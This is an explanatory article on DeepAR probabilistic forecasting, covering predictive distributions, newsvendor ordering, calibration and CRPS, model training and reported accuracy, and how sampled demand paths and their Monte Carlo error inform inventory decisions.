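# Probabilistic forecasting with DeepAR and the use of sampled paths in decisions

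## What is a probabilistic forecast, and what does a decision need from it?

A probabilistic forecast gives a probability for each value a future quantity could take, such as each possible level of next week's sales, whereas an ordinary forecast gives a single number. Meteorologists issue probabilistic forecasts for rain, the Bank of England issues them for inflation, and retailers use them to decide how much stock to hold.

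DeepAR is one method for producing probabilistic forecasts. Salinas, Flunkert and Gasthaus (2017) introduced it at Amazon Research in *DeepAR*, for businesses that must forecast thousands or millions of related quantities at once, such as the demand for every product a large retailer offers. It uses a neural network to simulate many possible futures, which a planner or a computer program can then use to choose an action.

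### From one number to a distribution

A time series is a sequence of observations at regular intervals. Suppose a shop records the weekly demand for a product, and the last six weeks brought 84, 131, 97, 62, 118 and 108 units. The shop wants to plan for the next three weeks, so its forecast horizon is three weeks. The shop may also have covariates, which are other variables that help explain the series, such as the week of the year, the price, or whether a promotion is running. Salinas and colleagues allow any covariate whose values are available for the future weeks as well as the past ones. The calendar and promotions the shop has already scheduled meet that condition, but next month's weather does not.

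A point forecast is a single number for each future week. For this shop, a natural choice would be 100 units, the average of the six weeks, but which number is best depends on how we penalise errors. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) demonstrated this with simulated daily values of a volatile asset and three imaginary forecasters, who made 100,000 predictions each. The statistician knew the process behind the data and always forecast its true mean, the optimist always forecast 5, and the pessimist always forecast 0.05. The statistician had the lowest squared error, at 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. The pessimist had the lowest absolute error, at 0.96 against 0.97 for the statistician. The optimist had the lowest error when it was measured as a proportion of the forecast.

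Even with the statistician's perfect knowledge, the best single number depends on how errors are penalised. The mean minimises expected squared error, the median minimises expected absolute error, and for this asset's lopsided distribution the median is less than half the mean. Anyone who reports only one number has therefore chosen a penalty for errors, often without noticing, and the person who uses the number may face a quite different penalty.

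Gneiting and Katzfuss (2014), in *Probabilistic Forecasting*, define a probabilistic forecast as a predictive distribution, which consists of the probabilities that a model assigns to the possible future values of a series, given its past. For a demand series, the distribution can be written as a function F, where F(y) is the probability that demand is y or less. The inverse of F gives the quantiles. The 0.9 quantile is the value that demand is at or below with probability 0.9, and the 0.5 quantile is the median.

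The crudest predictive distribution uses the frequencies of past values. *Stochastic Predictive Analytics for Stocks in the Newsvendor Problem* (Pury, 2025) includes this method among several for the products of a large online marketplace, where sales histories are often short. For the shop, this method gives each of the six past values a probability of one sixth. It gives no probability to demand above 131, which is hard to believe after only six weeks. Short histories like this one are a major reason to use DeepAR, which learns from the histories of many similar products together.

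### One week at a time, or all three together

When forecasting several weeks ahead, a model may estimate a distribution for each future step or a distribution over the entire horizon (Besher, Pathak and colleagues, 2026, in the survey *Beyond Point Forecasts*). A marginal distribution is the predictive distribution of one future period taken alone. The joint distribution covers all the future periods together, including how they depend on one another. A sample path is one simulated future over the horizon, drawn from the joint distribution. For the shop, a path is a sequence of three numbers.

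The table shows two imaginary models of the shop's next three weeks, with four sample paths from each.

| Path | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, path 1 | 70 | 65 | 75 | 210 |
| Model A, path 2 | 90 | 95 | 85 | 270 |
| Model A, path 3 | 110 | 105 | 115 | 330 |
| Model A, path 4 | 130 | 135 | 125 | 390 |
| Model B, path 1 | 70 | 135 | 85 | 290 |
| Model B, path 2 | 90 | 105 | 125 | 320 |
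| Model B, path 3 | 110 | 95 | 75 | 280 |
| Model B, path 4 | 130 | 65 | 115 | 310 |

Each column holds the same four numbers for A as for B, so the two models have identical marginal distributions for each week, but their joint distributions are very different. Under model A, a slow first week is followed by more slow weeks, and the three-week total ranges from 210 to 390. Under model B, a slow week tends to precede a busy one, and the total stays between 280 and 320. A shop that orders once for all three weeks would want to know which model is right, but weekly quantiles can't distinguish them.

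A sampled path also shows the values a series takes before it reaches its final one. Minimize Regret's *When Quantiles Do Not Suffice, Use Sample Paths Instead*, a blog post on forecasting, simulates a series that starts at 154 and adds a small drift and a random shock at each step. Two of its example paths reach 184 after twelve steps, but at the seventh step one is at 179 and the other is at 149.

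To simulate such paths, a model needs some account of how one period leads to the next. A recurrent neural network provides it by reading a series one period at a time. It keeps a list of numbers, the hidden state, and at each step it combines the old hidden state with the new input to compute an updated one:

h(t) = f(h(t − 1), input(t))

The function f is the same at every step, and training sets its parameters. After the last observation, the hidden state is a summary of the past whose size doesn't depend on the length of the series. Simple recurrent networks learn poorly from long series because the signal that adjusts their parameters during training tends to fade as it passes back through many steps. The long short-term memory (LSTM) cell, which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997, reduces that problem by carrying a second list of numbers, the cell state. In the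 version now in common use, three gates control the flow of information by multiplying values by numbers between 0 and 1. The forget gate sets how much of the old cell state stays, the input gate sets how much new information enters, and the output gate sets how much passes into the hidden state. An LSTM can therefore retain information such as last December's peak through many ordinary weeks. DeepAR builds its network from these cells and computes each period's distribution from the hidden state.

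### What an order needs to know

Using a predictive distribution to make a decision requires a loss for each combination of action and outcome. In the general case Gneiting describes, the best action is the one with the lowest expected loss under the distribution. Salinas and colleagues appeal to the same principle when they argue that probabilistic forecasts, unlike point forecasts, permit optimal decisions.

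The newsvendor problem is the standard small example. A seller must choose one order quantity before demand is known, with different costs for ordering too much and too little, and cannot restock. The mathematics goes back to 1888, when Francis Edgeworth asked how much cash a bank should hold against random withdrawals. Let s be the cost of each unit of demand that the seller cannot meet, and e the cost of each unit left over. If the seller orders Q and demand turns out to be D, the cost is

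s × max(D − Q, 0) + e × max(Q − D, 0)

Now consider ordering one unit more. With probability 1 − F(Q) demand exceeds Q, and the extra unit saves s. With probability F(Q) it does not, and the extra unit costs e. It pays to keep adding units for as long as the expected saving is larger than the expected cost, and the two balance when s × (1 − F(Q)) = e × F(Q). Rearranging gives

F(Q) = s / (s + e)

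So the best order is a quantile of demand, and the costs alone determine which quantile. *Confidence-based Optimization for the Newsvendor Problem* (2012) states the same rule and adds a version for demand in whole units, where the seller increases the order until one more unit would no longer lower the expected cost.

Suppose a lost sale costs the shop 9, a leftover unit costs it 1, and next week's demand follows a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 30. The ratio is 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9. The 0.9 quantile of a normal distribution lies 1.28 standard deviations above its mean, so the shop should order about 138 units. Its expected cost is then about 53, compared with about 120 if it orders the mean of 100 units. Even a perfect forecast of the mean leads to the wrong order, which is why *A bilevel framework for decision-making under uncertainty with contextual information*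 (2020) calls forecasting the mean and then optimising against it "fundamentally inconsistent" for the newsvendor.

Small mistakes in the order cost little, though. A proof in *What is the Value of Censored Data?* (2026) implies that the extra cost of a wrong order equals (s + e) times the area between the curve F and the level s / (s + e), measured from the best order to the one actually placed. That area is tiny near the best order, so ordering 130 instead of 138 raises the shop's expected cost by only about 2.

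The pinball loss, which scores a forecast of a single quantile, has the same form as the newsvendor's cost. When the outcome exceeds the forecast, the loss is the shortfall multiplied by the quantile level. When the outcome is lower, the loss is the excess multiplied by one minus that level. If the forecast for the 0.9 quantile is 138, demand of 158 gives a loss of 0.9 × 20 = 18, and demand of 118 gives a loss of 0.1 × 20 = 2. Multiplied by ten, these losses equal the shop's costs of 9 for each missing unit and 1 for each spare one. The true quantile minimises the expected pinball loss (*Forecasting Multivariate Time Series under Predictive Heterogeneity*, 2026) for the same reason that it solves the newsvendor problem. Products that sell in large volumes produce large losses, so comparisons across products need some adjustment. *Automobile demand forecasting* (2025) divides the loss by the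 average change in the series from one period to the next.

### Judging the whole distribution

All of this assumes that the shop has the right distribution. Suppose its model has the right mean but gives a standard deviation of 20 when the true value is 30. The shop would order about 126 units, expecting to run out in one week out of ten, but would run out in about one out of five. Its expected cost would be 58, up from 53 with the right distribution.

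That model is poorly calibrated, meaning its stated probabilities don't match observed frequencies. Over many weeks, demand should fall below a calibrated model's 0.9 quantile 90% of the time, and likewise for every other quantile. To check all quantiles at once, statisticians compute F at each week's actual outcome, using that week's forecast. If the forecasts are calibrated, these values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Values that cluster near both 0 and 1 often mean the distributions are too narrow, and the shop's overconfident model would produce this pattern.

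Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) showed by simulation, in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, that calibration alone is a weak test. In each of 10,000 rounds they drew a centre at random and then drew the outcome from a normal distribution around it, with standard deviation 1. The ideal forecaster knew the centre each time. The "climatological" forecaster ignored it and always gave the long-run distribution of all outcomes. The "unfocused" forecaster blended the right distribution with a copy shifted up or down. The fourth, which they took from the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, picked at random in each round among three faulty distributions, one too high, one too low and one too wide.

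| Forecaster | Outcomes inside the 90% interval | Average width of that interval | CRPS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | 0.56 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 | 0.78 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 | 0.63 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 | 0.61 |

The second column, unlike the first, identifies the ideal forecaster because it measures sharpness, which is how concentrated the predictive distributions are. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, and it is useful only if they are also calibrated, since anyone can publish narrow intervals. Gneiting and colleagues therefore recommend maximising sharpness subject to calibration.

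Sharper forecasts can also save money. When demand is normally distributed and the newsvendor orders the best quantity, the expected cost is proportional to the standard deviation of the forecast. If the shop used its knowledge of promotions to cut that standard deviation from 30 to 15, and the forecasts stayed calibrated, its expected cost would fall by half.

The last column gives the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which rewards calibration and sharpness in a single number. For a predictive distribution F and an outcome x, it is the squared gap between F and a perfect forecast, added up over all values y:

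CRPS(F, x) = ∫ (F(y) − 1{y ≥ x})² dy

where 1{y ≥ x} equals 1 if y is at least x and 0 otherwise. Gneiting and colleagues also give an equivalent form that suits a model whose output is a set of samples. It takes the average distance between a sample and the outcome, then subtracts half the average distance between two samples. In week 1 both models in the shop's table have the samples 70, 90, 110 and 130. If actual demand is 120, the average distance to the outcome is 25, the average distance between samples is also 25, and the CRPS is 25 − 12.5 = 12.5 units. For a point forecast the score reduces to the absolute error, so a forecast of 100 would have scored 20.

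The CRPS is a proper scoring rule. In the convention of *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), where lower scores are better, this means that the true distribution achieves the lowest expected score, so a forecaster gains nothing by reporting anything else. The CRPS also equals twice the pinball loss averaged over all quantile levels. In effect it averages the newsvendor's cost over all ratios of shortage cost to excess cost, so a model with a good average may still do badly at a particular shop's ratio. The weekly CRPS also misses differences that matter when planning beyond a single week. For each week, models A and B have the same samples, so their weekly CRPS is the same whatever demand turns out to be, although their forecasts for the month differ sharply.

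The newsvendor has an easier problem than most companies that use forecasts. The newsvendor knows the true distribution of demand and decides for only one period, so one quantile is enough to make the decision. A company that uses DeepAR has a finite set of simulated futures from a network that has learned imperfectly from past data, and many of its decisions cover several periods. It can pass these sampled paths to an optimiser, a program that searches for the action with the lowest average cost across them. Is the resulting decision a good one?

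## How does DeepAR learn a predictive distribution?

Decisions made from sampled paths depend on the distribution that produced them. DeepAR builds this distribution one period at a time. It estimates the probabilities for next week's value, then the probabilities for the week after given that value, and so on to the end of the horizon.

### From a joint distribution to single weeks

Let z(t) be the value of a series in week t. The shop knows weeks 1 to 6 and wants a joint distribution for weeks 7, 8 and 9. The rules of probability allow us to write any such distribution as a product:

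P(z(7), z(8), z(9) | past) = P(z(7) | past) × P(z(8) | past, z(7)) × P(z(9) | past, z(7), z(8))

The bar means "given", so each factor is the distribution of one week given all the weeks before it. The equation holds exactly for every joint distribution. The factors also describe the dependence between weeks. Models A and B differ in these conditional distributions. In the shop's table of sample paths, a first week of 70 is followed by a second week of 65 under model A and 135 under model B.

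A network could instead compute the distributions of all three weeks in one pass and multiply them together. Januschowski (2017), in *Forecasting at Amazon*, a talk on his Berlin team's methods, notes that such feed-forward networks produce uncorrelated outputs for different weeks, tend to need more data, and work only for fixed lengths of history and horizon. Neither model A nor model B would be possible without correlation between weeks.

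DeepAR keeps the product of conditionals and makes two approximations. The first replaces "all the weeks before" with the hidden state of an LSTM network, which takes in the previous value and the current covariates x(t) at each step:

h(t) = f(h(t − 1), z(t − 1), x(t))

The second approximation assumes that each week's distribution belongs to a family with a known formula, such as the normal distribution. A final layer of the network turns h(t) into the parameters of that family, θ(t). Salinas and colleagues call the resulting distribution the likelihood, ℓ(z | θ(t)), and the forecast for the shop becomes

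ℓ(z(7) | θ(7)) × ℓ(z(8) | θ(8)) × ℓ(z(9) | θ(9))

Because z(7) is an input to h(8), the parameters for week 8 depend on the value of week 7. The marginal distribution of week 8 is therefore a mixture over the possible values of week 7, and it usually has no closed-form expression. DeepAR simulates it by ancestral sampling, drawing a value for week 7 and feeding it back into the network. The open-source version from Nixtla, a forecasting software company, has the same three parts: a recurrent update, a linear layer that gives the parameters, and a random draw.

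The original experiments used only a few covariates, namely the age of the series, its position in the calendar (such as the week of the year) and one category. The category was a broad product group for Amazon's products and the individual series for the smaller datasets. The network represents each category by an embedding, a short list of numbers that it learns during training. According to AWS's documentation, *How the DeepAR Algorithm Works*, the commercial version also feeds the network older values of the series directly. For hourly data these are the values from about one, two and three days earlier, so the hidden state doesn't have to carry the daily pattern by itself.

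### Choosing the shape of each week's distribution

For measurements such as electricity use, DeepAR uses a normal (Gaussian) distribution. The final layer computes its mean μ and standard deviation σ from the hidden state:

μ = a·h(t) + b

σ = log(1 + exp(c·h(t) + d))

Training sets the weights a, b, c and d. The second formula is the softplus function, which is always positive, as a standard deviation must be.

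Sales are counts, and for many products most weeks have few sales or none. For these series DeepAR uses the negative binomial distribution, with mean μ and shape α, both of which pass through the softplus function:

P(z) = Γ(z + 1/α) / (Γ(z + 1) × Γ(1/α)) × (1 / (1 + αμ))^(1/α) × (αμ / (1 + αμ))^z

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers that aren't whole. The formula is easier to understand through its variance:

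variance = μ + αμ²

Suppose the network predicts a product's weekly sales with a negative binomial distribution that has a mean of 10 and a shape of 0.5. The variance is 10 + 0.5 × 10² = 60, so the standard deviation is about 7.7. The Poisson distribution, the simplest choice for counts, always has a variance equal to its mean, which here is 10. It would put the probability of a week without sales at about 1 in 22,000, whereas the negative binomial puts it at 1 in 36. The shape parameter lets the network represent demand that comes in bursts.

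A normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the negative binomial would assign a probability of about 10% to negative sales. Both distributions have a 0.9 quantile of 20 units, so a newsvendor with a cost ratio of 0.9 would order the same amount under either. At a cost ratio of 0.99, the newsvendor would order 35 units under the negative binomial and 28 under the normal.

DeepAR can use other families of distributions if we can sample from them and differentiate their log-probability with respect to their parameters. Salinas and colleagues mention the beta distribution for proportions and the Bernoulli distribution for yes-or-no outcomes. The modeler chooses the family before training, and training can't change it. For example, a negative binomial has a single peak, so it can't represent a week in which a product will sell either very little or a lot, depending on whether a rival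 runs out of stock.

### Training one network on every series

Classical methods fit a separate model to each series. According to Januschowski, this suits a company's total sales, which form one long, smooth series that several economists can study closely. It doesn't suit individual products, where there may be millions of series per scientist, with short histories, low counts and new items arriving all the time. A model fitted to one product can't learn from the others, and a new product has no history to fit.

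DeepAR is a global model, meaning all series share one set of weights. The network for Amazon's largest dataset had three LSTM layers of 120 cells each, or roughly 300,000 weights for about 535,000 products. Two products' forecasts differ only because the products have different histories and covariates.

Training searches for the weights that maximise the log-likelihood, which is the sum, over all series and weeks, of the log of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened:

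L = Σ over series i, Σ over weeks t, log ℓ(z_i(t) | θ_i(t))

Suppose the network predicts the distribution above, with mean 10 and shape 0.5, and the product sells 3 units. The probability of 3 is 0.064, and its log is −2.74. With a mean of 5, the probability would have been 0.119 and its log −2.13. Training adjusts the weights to increase this log probability, so a similar history and covariates lead to a lower mean next time. Over many weeks, these adjustments balance out. Like the CRPS, the log-likelihood is a proper score, so training moves the predicted distribution towards the true one.

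AWS's *Tune a DeepAR Model* lists the negative of the same quantity as the training loss of the commercial service. AWS recommends choosing settings such as the number of cells by their forecast accuracy on a separate test set.

DeepAR trains on windows cut from the series. Each window has a stretch of history followed by a stretch to predict, and both lengths are fixed. For Amazon's weekly sales, each stretch was 52 weeks. A series can supply one window starting in its first week, another starting in its second, and so on. For the largest dataset, Salinas and colleagues used two million windows, about four per product.

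A window may also begin before the product existed, with zeros filling the gap. The network learns from these windows and the age covariate how new products tend to sell, so it can forecast a product with three weeks of sales. During training, it receives the true previous value at each step, which is called teacher forcing. In a real forecast, it must use values it has sampled itself.

Sharing weights across series helps only if the dataset has enough related series. According to AWS's *Use the SageMaker AI DeepAR forecasting algorithm*, DeepAR starts to beat standard methods when there are hundreds of them, while for a single series a classical method might well be more accurate.

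### Weeks when nobody could buy

A product that is out of stock for a week sells nothing, whatever the demand. If the forecaster records zero demand for that week, the model learns that demand is low. The retailer then orders less and runs out again. Salinas and colleagues warn that in a supply chain this can become a "disastrous downward spiral".

They treat such weeks as missing. The network still needs an input for the following week, so training replaces the missing value with a random draw from the model's own distribution. It also leaves the missing week out of the log-likelihood, so the draw isn't scored as if it were an observed value.

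Januschowski showed the effect on one product while discussing Amazon's earlier statistical models in his talk. His charts marked a day as out of stock if the product was unavailable for at least 80% of that day. When the model didn't use those marks, its forecast fell to zero and stayed well below actual demand. When it treated the marked days as missing, its uncertainty grew during the gap and the forecast was no longer too low. The DeepAR paper reports no experiment of this kind, because unobserved demand can't be scored in the usual way.

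Marking sales during stockouts as missing requires an accurate record of stockouts and discards some information. If a product sold 40 units and then ran out, demand was at least 40, but the network can't learn from that lower bound when the value is missing.

### Best-sellers and slow sellers

At Amazon, a few products sell in huge quantities and most hardly sell. The number of products with a given sales rate roughly follows a power law, falling as a power of that rate. This skew causes two problems for a global model, and DeepAR has a separate fix for each.

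DeepAR uses the same weights for a series that hovers around 1 and another that hovers around 50,000, but the gates of an LSTM respond usefully only to a limited range of inputs. DeepAR therefore divides every input by a scale ν, which is one plus the average of the series over the history in the window. Adding one prevents division by zero when a product has sold nothing. The shop's six weeks average 100, so ν is 101, and the network receives 0.83, 1.30, 0.96, 0.61, 1.17 and 1.07. A product that sells a hundred times as much in the same pattern would produce almost the same inputs.

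The outputs then need to return to the original units. For the normal distribution, DeepAR multiplies the mean and the standard deviation by ν. For the negative binomial it multiplies the mean by ν and divides the shape by the square root of ν:

μ = ν × softplus(first output)

α = softplus(second output) / √ν

The square root gives large products relatively narrower forecasts. The product with mean 10 and shape 0.5 has a standard deviation equal to 77% of its mean. If its ν were 10 and the network produced the same outputs for a product with a ν of 1,000, that second product would have a mean of 1,000, a shape of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 226, or 23% of the mean. This scaling is only a starting point, and the network can learn a different relationship for particular products.

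The second problem is that training would rarely sample the best-sellers. If 990 of 1,000 products sell one unit a week and the other 10 sell 1,000 each, those ten account for 91% of all units sold. But if training picks products at random, only 1% of its windows come from them. DeepAR instead picks windows with probability proportional to ν, which raises the ten products' share of the windows to 83%.

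DeepAR needs both scaling and weighted sampling. With scaling alone, the network would fit the slow sellers, whose sales often follow different patterns from those of best-sellers. Weighted sampling would make the best-sellers appear often in training, but without scaling their sales figures would be too large for the network to use well. Training a separate model for each range of sales volume doesn't solve the problem either. Januschowski points out that a power law has no natural place to cut, and a group of similar products would itself be skewed in the same way.

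Weighted sampling also changes the training objective. In effect, it multiplies each product's log-likelihood by the product's scale, so an error on a best-seller counts for more. That suits a retailer that cares about total units, but may not suit one that needs reliable forecasts for slow sellers.

How best to sample products for training is still an open question at Amazon. In *Goldilocks* (2025), Quenneville-Bélair compared six schemes for training MQ-CNN, an Amazon network that outputs quantiles directly. He sorted millions of products into 100 groups with equal total demand. The simplest scheme picked a group at random and then a product within it. Groups of best-sellers have few members, so each best-seller is picked often, which is close to DeepAR's rule. On Amazon data from a later year, this scheme had the lowest loss, at 0.53, while the others ranged from 0.60 to 0.82. On M5, a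 public dataset from ten American stores that was not used in training, a scheme that favoured groups with large current errors did best, with a loss of 0.43 against 0.46 for the simplest scheme.

### How accurate was it?

The main test in the DeepAR paper uses ρ-risk, where ρ is a quantile level such as 0.9. For each product, the forecaster sums each sample path over a span of weeks, takes the ρ-quantile of those totals, and compares it with the actual total using the pinball loss. The ρ-risk is twice this loss, summed over all products and divided by total demand.

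The formula printed in the supplement to the 2017 paper is wrong. With Z as the actual total and Ẑ as the forecast quantile, it reads

L(Z, Ẑ) = 2(Ẑ − Z) × (ρ × 1{Ẑ > Z} − (1 − ρ) × 1{Ẑ ≤ Z})

This attaches the weight ρ to forecasts that are too high, when it belongs to forecasts that are too low. For the shop's 0.9 quantile forecast of 138 and demand of 158, the loss should be 36, but the printed formula gives 4. For demand of 118, the loss should be 4, but the formula gives 36. If the printed formula were used to score forecasts of the 0.9 quantile, the 0.1 quantile would score best. The correct formula, which Quenneville-Bélair prints, swaps ρ and 1 − ρ. The two versions are identical at ρ = 0.5, so the error affects only the definition of the 0.9-risk. It is probably in the write-up and not in the experiments, since the main text says the metric measures the accuracy of the ρ-quantile.

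Salinas and colleagues ran the test on three sets of sales data. The first, "parts", is public and has 50 months of sales for 1,046 items from an American car company. The other two, "ec-sub" and "ec", are Amazon's own weekly sales of 39,700 and 534,884 products. The researchers forecast the year after 7 September 2014 for both Amazon sets.

The DeepAR paper compares the model with four established methods. Croston's method is an old technique for products that sell only now and then, ETS is exponential smoothing, and Snyder's method is a negative binomial model for slow-moving stock. The fourth, ISSM, is an earlier Amazon model from *Bayesian Intermittent Demand Forecasting for Large Inventories* (Seeger, Salinas and Flunkert, 2016). It describes each product by a hidden level that drifts at random, and it has separate probabilities for weeks with no sales, one sale, or more.

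The comparison also included two simplified networks. "Rnn-gaussian" uses a normal distribution, a simpler form of scaling and no weighted sampling. "Rnn-negbin" uses the negative binomial but neither scaling nor weighted sampling. The table gives the average risk over several spans at ρ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.9, relative to the strongest earlier method on each dataset, so lower is better. For Croston's method, it gives only the ρ = 0.5 results.

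| Method | parts | ec-sub | ec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croston | 1.97 | 1.20 | 1.34 |
| ETS | 1.23 | 1.07 | 1.11 |
| Snyder | 1.00 | 1.16 | 1.05 |
| ISSM | 1.08 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| rnn-gaussian | 1.19 | 1.21 | 1.01 |
| rnn-negbin | 0.99 | 1.17 | 0.93 |
| DeepAR | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

DeepAR has the lowest average risk on all three datasets, 6%, 23% and 15% below the best earlier method. Januschowski reported the same 15% reduction for half a million clothing and similar products in the United States, probably the ec dataset. Training, forecasting and scoring took under ten hours on one machine with a single GPU.

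The simplified networks support using scaling and weighted sampling together, but they can't show how much each contributes because no experiment removes only one. Removing both raises the average risk from 0.77 to 1.17 on ec-sub, but only from 0.94 to 0.99 on parts, which has no power law. The evidence for the negative binomial is clearest on parts, where sampling should matter least and using a normal distribution still raises the risk to 1.19.

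DeepAR's largest gains are on Amazon data that outsiders can't examine, measured against a baseline built by the same team. The Amazon results also use a single starting date, so all the products went through the same autumn and Christmas. The only test of quantiles on public data was on parts, where the gain was 6%. For hourly electricity use and road traffic, Salinas and colleagues scored only point forecasts, comparing DeepAR with a matrix factorisation method. DeepAR's total absolute error was 7% of total electricity use, against 16% for matrix factorisation, and 17% against 20% for traffic.

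The abstract of the paper's first version reported improvements of around 15%. The abstract of the 2020 version, published in the *International Journal of Forecasting* with Januschowski as a fourth author, gives no such figure and describes the forecasts only as more accurate than those of other leading methods.

DeepAR also learned how uncertainty changes over the year. ISSM assumes that uncertainty grows linearly with the forecast horizon. DeepAR's uncertainty, added up over the whole ec dataset, grew too, but not linearly. It rose in the last quarter of the year and fell again soon afterwards, as one would expect from Christmas shopping.

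The averages hide a large difference between short and long spans. These are the relative risks on ec:

| Forecast | DeepAR, ρ = 0.5 | DeepAR, ρ = 0.9 | rnn-negbin, ρ = 0.5 | rnn-negbin, ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total of the first 2 weeks | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Total of the first 8 weeks | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 1.12 |
| Total of a long span starting 3 weeks ahead | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.33 |
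| Single weeks, averaged over 33 weeks | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

DeepAR's advantage over ISSM is large for the first two weeks but disappears over the long span, which lasts twelve weeks by the paper's definition and nine according to one of its captions. On ec-sub the long-span figures are 0.93 and 1.03. On ec, the network without scaling or weighted sampling has a better long-span median than DeepAR, but its 0.9 quantile, which the shop uses to place orders, is much worse. A retailer whose suppliers take three weeks to deliver, and that must then cover the next two or three months, would have done about as well with ISSM, Amazon's older model.

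## How are sample paths drawn, and how many are needed?

DeepAR forecasts beyond the next week by ancestral sampling, which draws a path one period at a time and treats each drawn value as if it were an observation. The sampling is called ancestral because each value is drawn after the values it depends on, its ancestors.

### Drawing a path by hand

To forecast the shop's demand for weeks 7 to 9, the procedure is:

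1. Run the network over the six observed weeks, feeding in the true values, and save the final hidden state.
2. Compute the parameters of the next week's distribution from the hidden state.
3. Draw one value at random from that distribution.
4. Feed the drawn value back into the network, together with the following week's covariates, to update the hidden state.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the end of the horizon. The drawn values form one sample path.
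6. Return to the hidden state saved in step 1 and repeat steps 2 to 5 for each further path.

A much simpler model can stand in for the network. Suppose the shop's demand follows the rule

z(t) = 50 + 0.5 × z(t − 1) + 20 × ε(t)

where ε(t) is a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Week 6 brought 108 units, so week 7 has a mean of 50 + 54 = 104. If the first random number is 0.8, the path's value for week 7 is 104 + 16 = 120. We then proceed as if the shop had really sold 120 units, which makes the mean for week 8 equal to 50 + 60 = 110. A second random number of 0.3 gives 116, and so on.

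| Path | Random numbers | Week 7 | Week 8 | Week 9 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8, 0.3, −0.5 | 120 | 116 | 98 | 334 |
| 2 | −1.2, −0.4, 0.6 | 80 | 82 | 103 | 265 |
| 3 | 0.2, 1.4, −0.2 | 108 | 132 | 112 | 352 |

Path 2 starts with a slow week, which lowers its mean for week 8 to 90. The dependence between weeks comes entirely from feeding the drawn values back. Under this rule, a drawn value can change only the next week's mean. In DeepAR, the value passes through the hidden state, so it can also change the spread, and its influence can last for many weeks.

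### Reading answers off the paths

To find a quantile for a single week, we sort that week's values across the paths. With 200 paths, the 0.9 quantile is the 180th smallest value. For a quantile of the three-week total, we add up the three weeks in each path and then sort the totals, as Salinas and colleagues did when they scored forecasts over spans of weeks. In the table, the median total is 334.

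The estimated probability of an event is the share of sampled paths on which it happens. Suppose the shop has 230 units in stock and no delivery is due before week 9. By the end of week 8, cumulative demand is 236 on path 1, 162 on path 2 and 240 on path 3. The shop runs out on two of the three paths, so the estimated probability of a stockout is 67%. Three paths are far too few for a reliable estimate. This model is simple enough to solve exactly, and the true probability is 25%.

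Minimize Regret uses cumulative sums to time an order. A company has 900 units in stock, deliveries take two months, and it accepts a stockout in one case out of ten. The analyst computes the running total of demand along each path, finds the first month in which the 0.9 quantile of that total exceeds 900, and orders two months earlier. The post wrongly gives the probability of running out by that month as more than 90% instead of more than 10%, but the ordering rule is right. To size the order, the analyst sums demand along each path over months 6 to 8, which the delivery must cover, and takes the 0.9 quantile of those sums, 554 units.

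Forecasters can also use paths to answer questions about order and duration. Nixtla's 2026 tutorial *Simulation Paths* gives the example of an electricity price that stays above $70 for at least three hours in a row. The share of paths that contain such a run is an estimate of its probability, which can't be computed from hourly intervals alone.

### Why weekly quantiles don't add up

Adding the 0.9 quantiles of the three weeks does not give the 0.9 quantile of the total. In the shop's model, the weekly quantiles are about 130, 131 and 130, which add up to 391, while the 0.9 quantile of the total is 371. A shop that ordered 391 units would cover demand about 95% of the time and would buy 20 more units than its target requires.

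The shortcut assumes that all three weeks are high at once. A week reaches or exceeds its 0.9 quantile one time in ten, but three such weeks in a row are much rarer unless the weeks rise and fall together. Models A and B from the first section show both cases. Under either model, the 0.75 quantiles of the three weeks are 110, 105 and 115, which add up to 330. Under model A, where the four paths rank in the same order every week, 330 is also the 0.75 quantile of the total. Under model B, the 0.75 quantile of the total is 310.

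For products that rarely sell, adding weekly quantiles can instead give too low a total. Suppose a product sells one unit in 5% of weeks and otherwise none, independently from week to week. The 0.9 quantile is zero every week, so the sum is zero. But the chance of at least one sale in three weeks is 14%, so the 0.9 quantile of the three-week total is one unit. A retailer that added weekly quantiles would never stock the product. We can't correct for this with a fixed safety margin, because the size and sign of the error depend on the joint distribution.

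### How far off is an estimate from 200 paths?

Salinas and colleagues drew 200 paths for each forecast. A second set of 200 would give slightly different quantiles, even if the network's distribution were perfect. This variation is Monte Carlo error, which comes from using a finite number of random draws.

To see how large it is, count how many of the paths fall below the true 0.9 quantile. Each path does so with probability 0.9, so the count averages 180, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.9 × 0.1), or about 4.2. In 95% of cases, the share of paths below the true quantile is between 0.86 and 0.94. The empirical 0.9 quantile therefore sits at a true level somewhere in roughly that range. For a quantile level q and N paths, the range is

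q ± 1.96 × √(q(1 − q) / N)

An order meant to leave the shop short one week in ten might instead leave it short one week in seven, or one in seventeen.

To convert the error into units of demand, we divide by the probability density f at the quantile:

standard error of the quantile ≈ √(q(1 − q) / N) / f

*Monte Carlo and Quasi-Monte Carlo Density Estimation via Conditioning* (2019) points out that f is generally difficult to estimate, which makes this interval harder to compute in practice than the first. For the shop's original forecast, a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 30, f is known. The table gives the 95% range for several numbers of paths.

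| Paths | True level of the estimated 0.9 quantile | Error in the shop's order of 138 | Paths expected above the 0.99 quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.84 to 0.96 | ± 10 units | 1 |
| 200 | 0.86 to 0.94 | ± 7 units | 2 |
| 1,000 | 0.88 to 0.92 | ± 3 units | 10 |
| 10,000 | 0.894 to 0.906 | ± 1 unit | 100 |

The error shrinks with the square root of N, so halving it takes four times as many paths. An astronomy paper, *A statistical test on the reliability of the non-coevality of stars* (2016), uses the same formula to calculate how many simulations are needed to estimate a critical value to within 1%. The shop would need about 1,400 paths for a standard error of 1% of its order.

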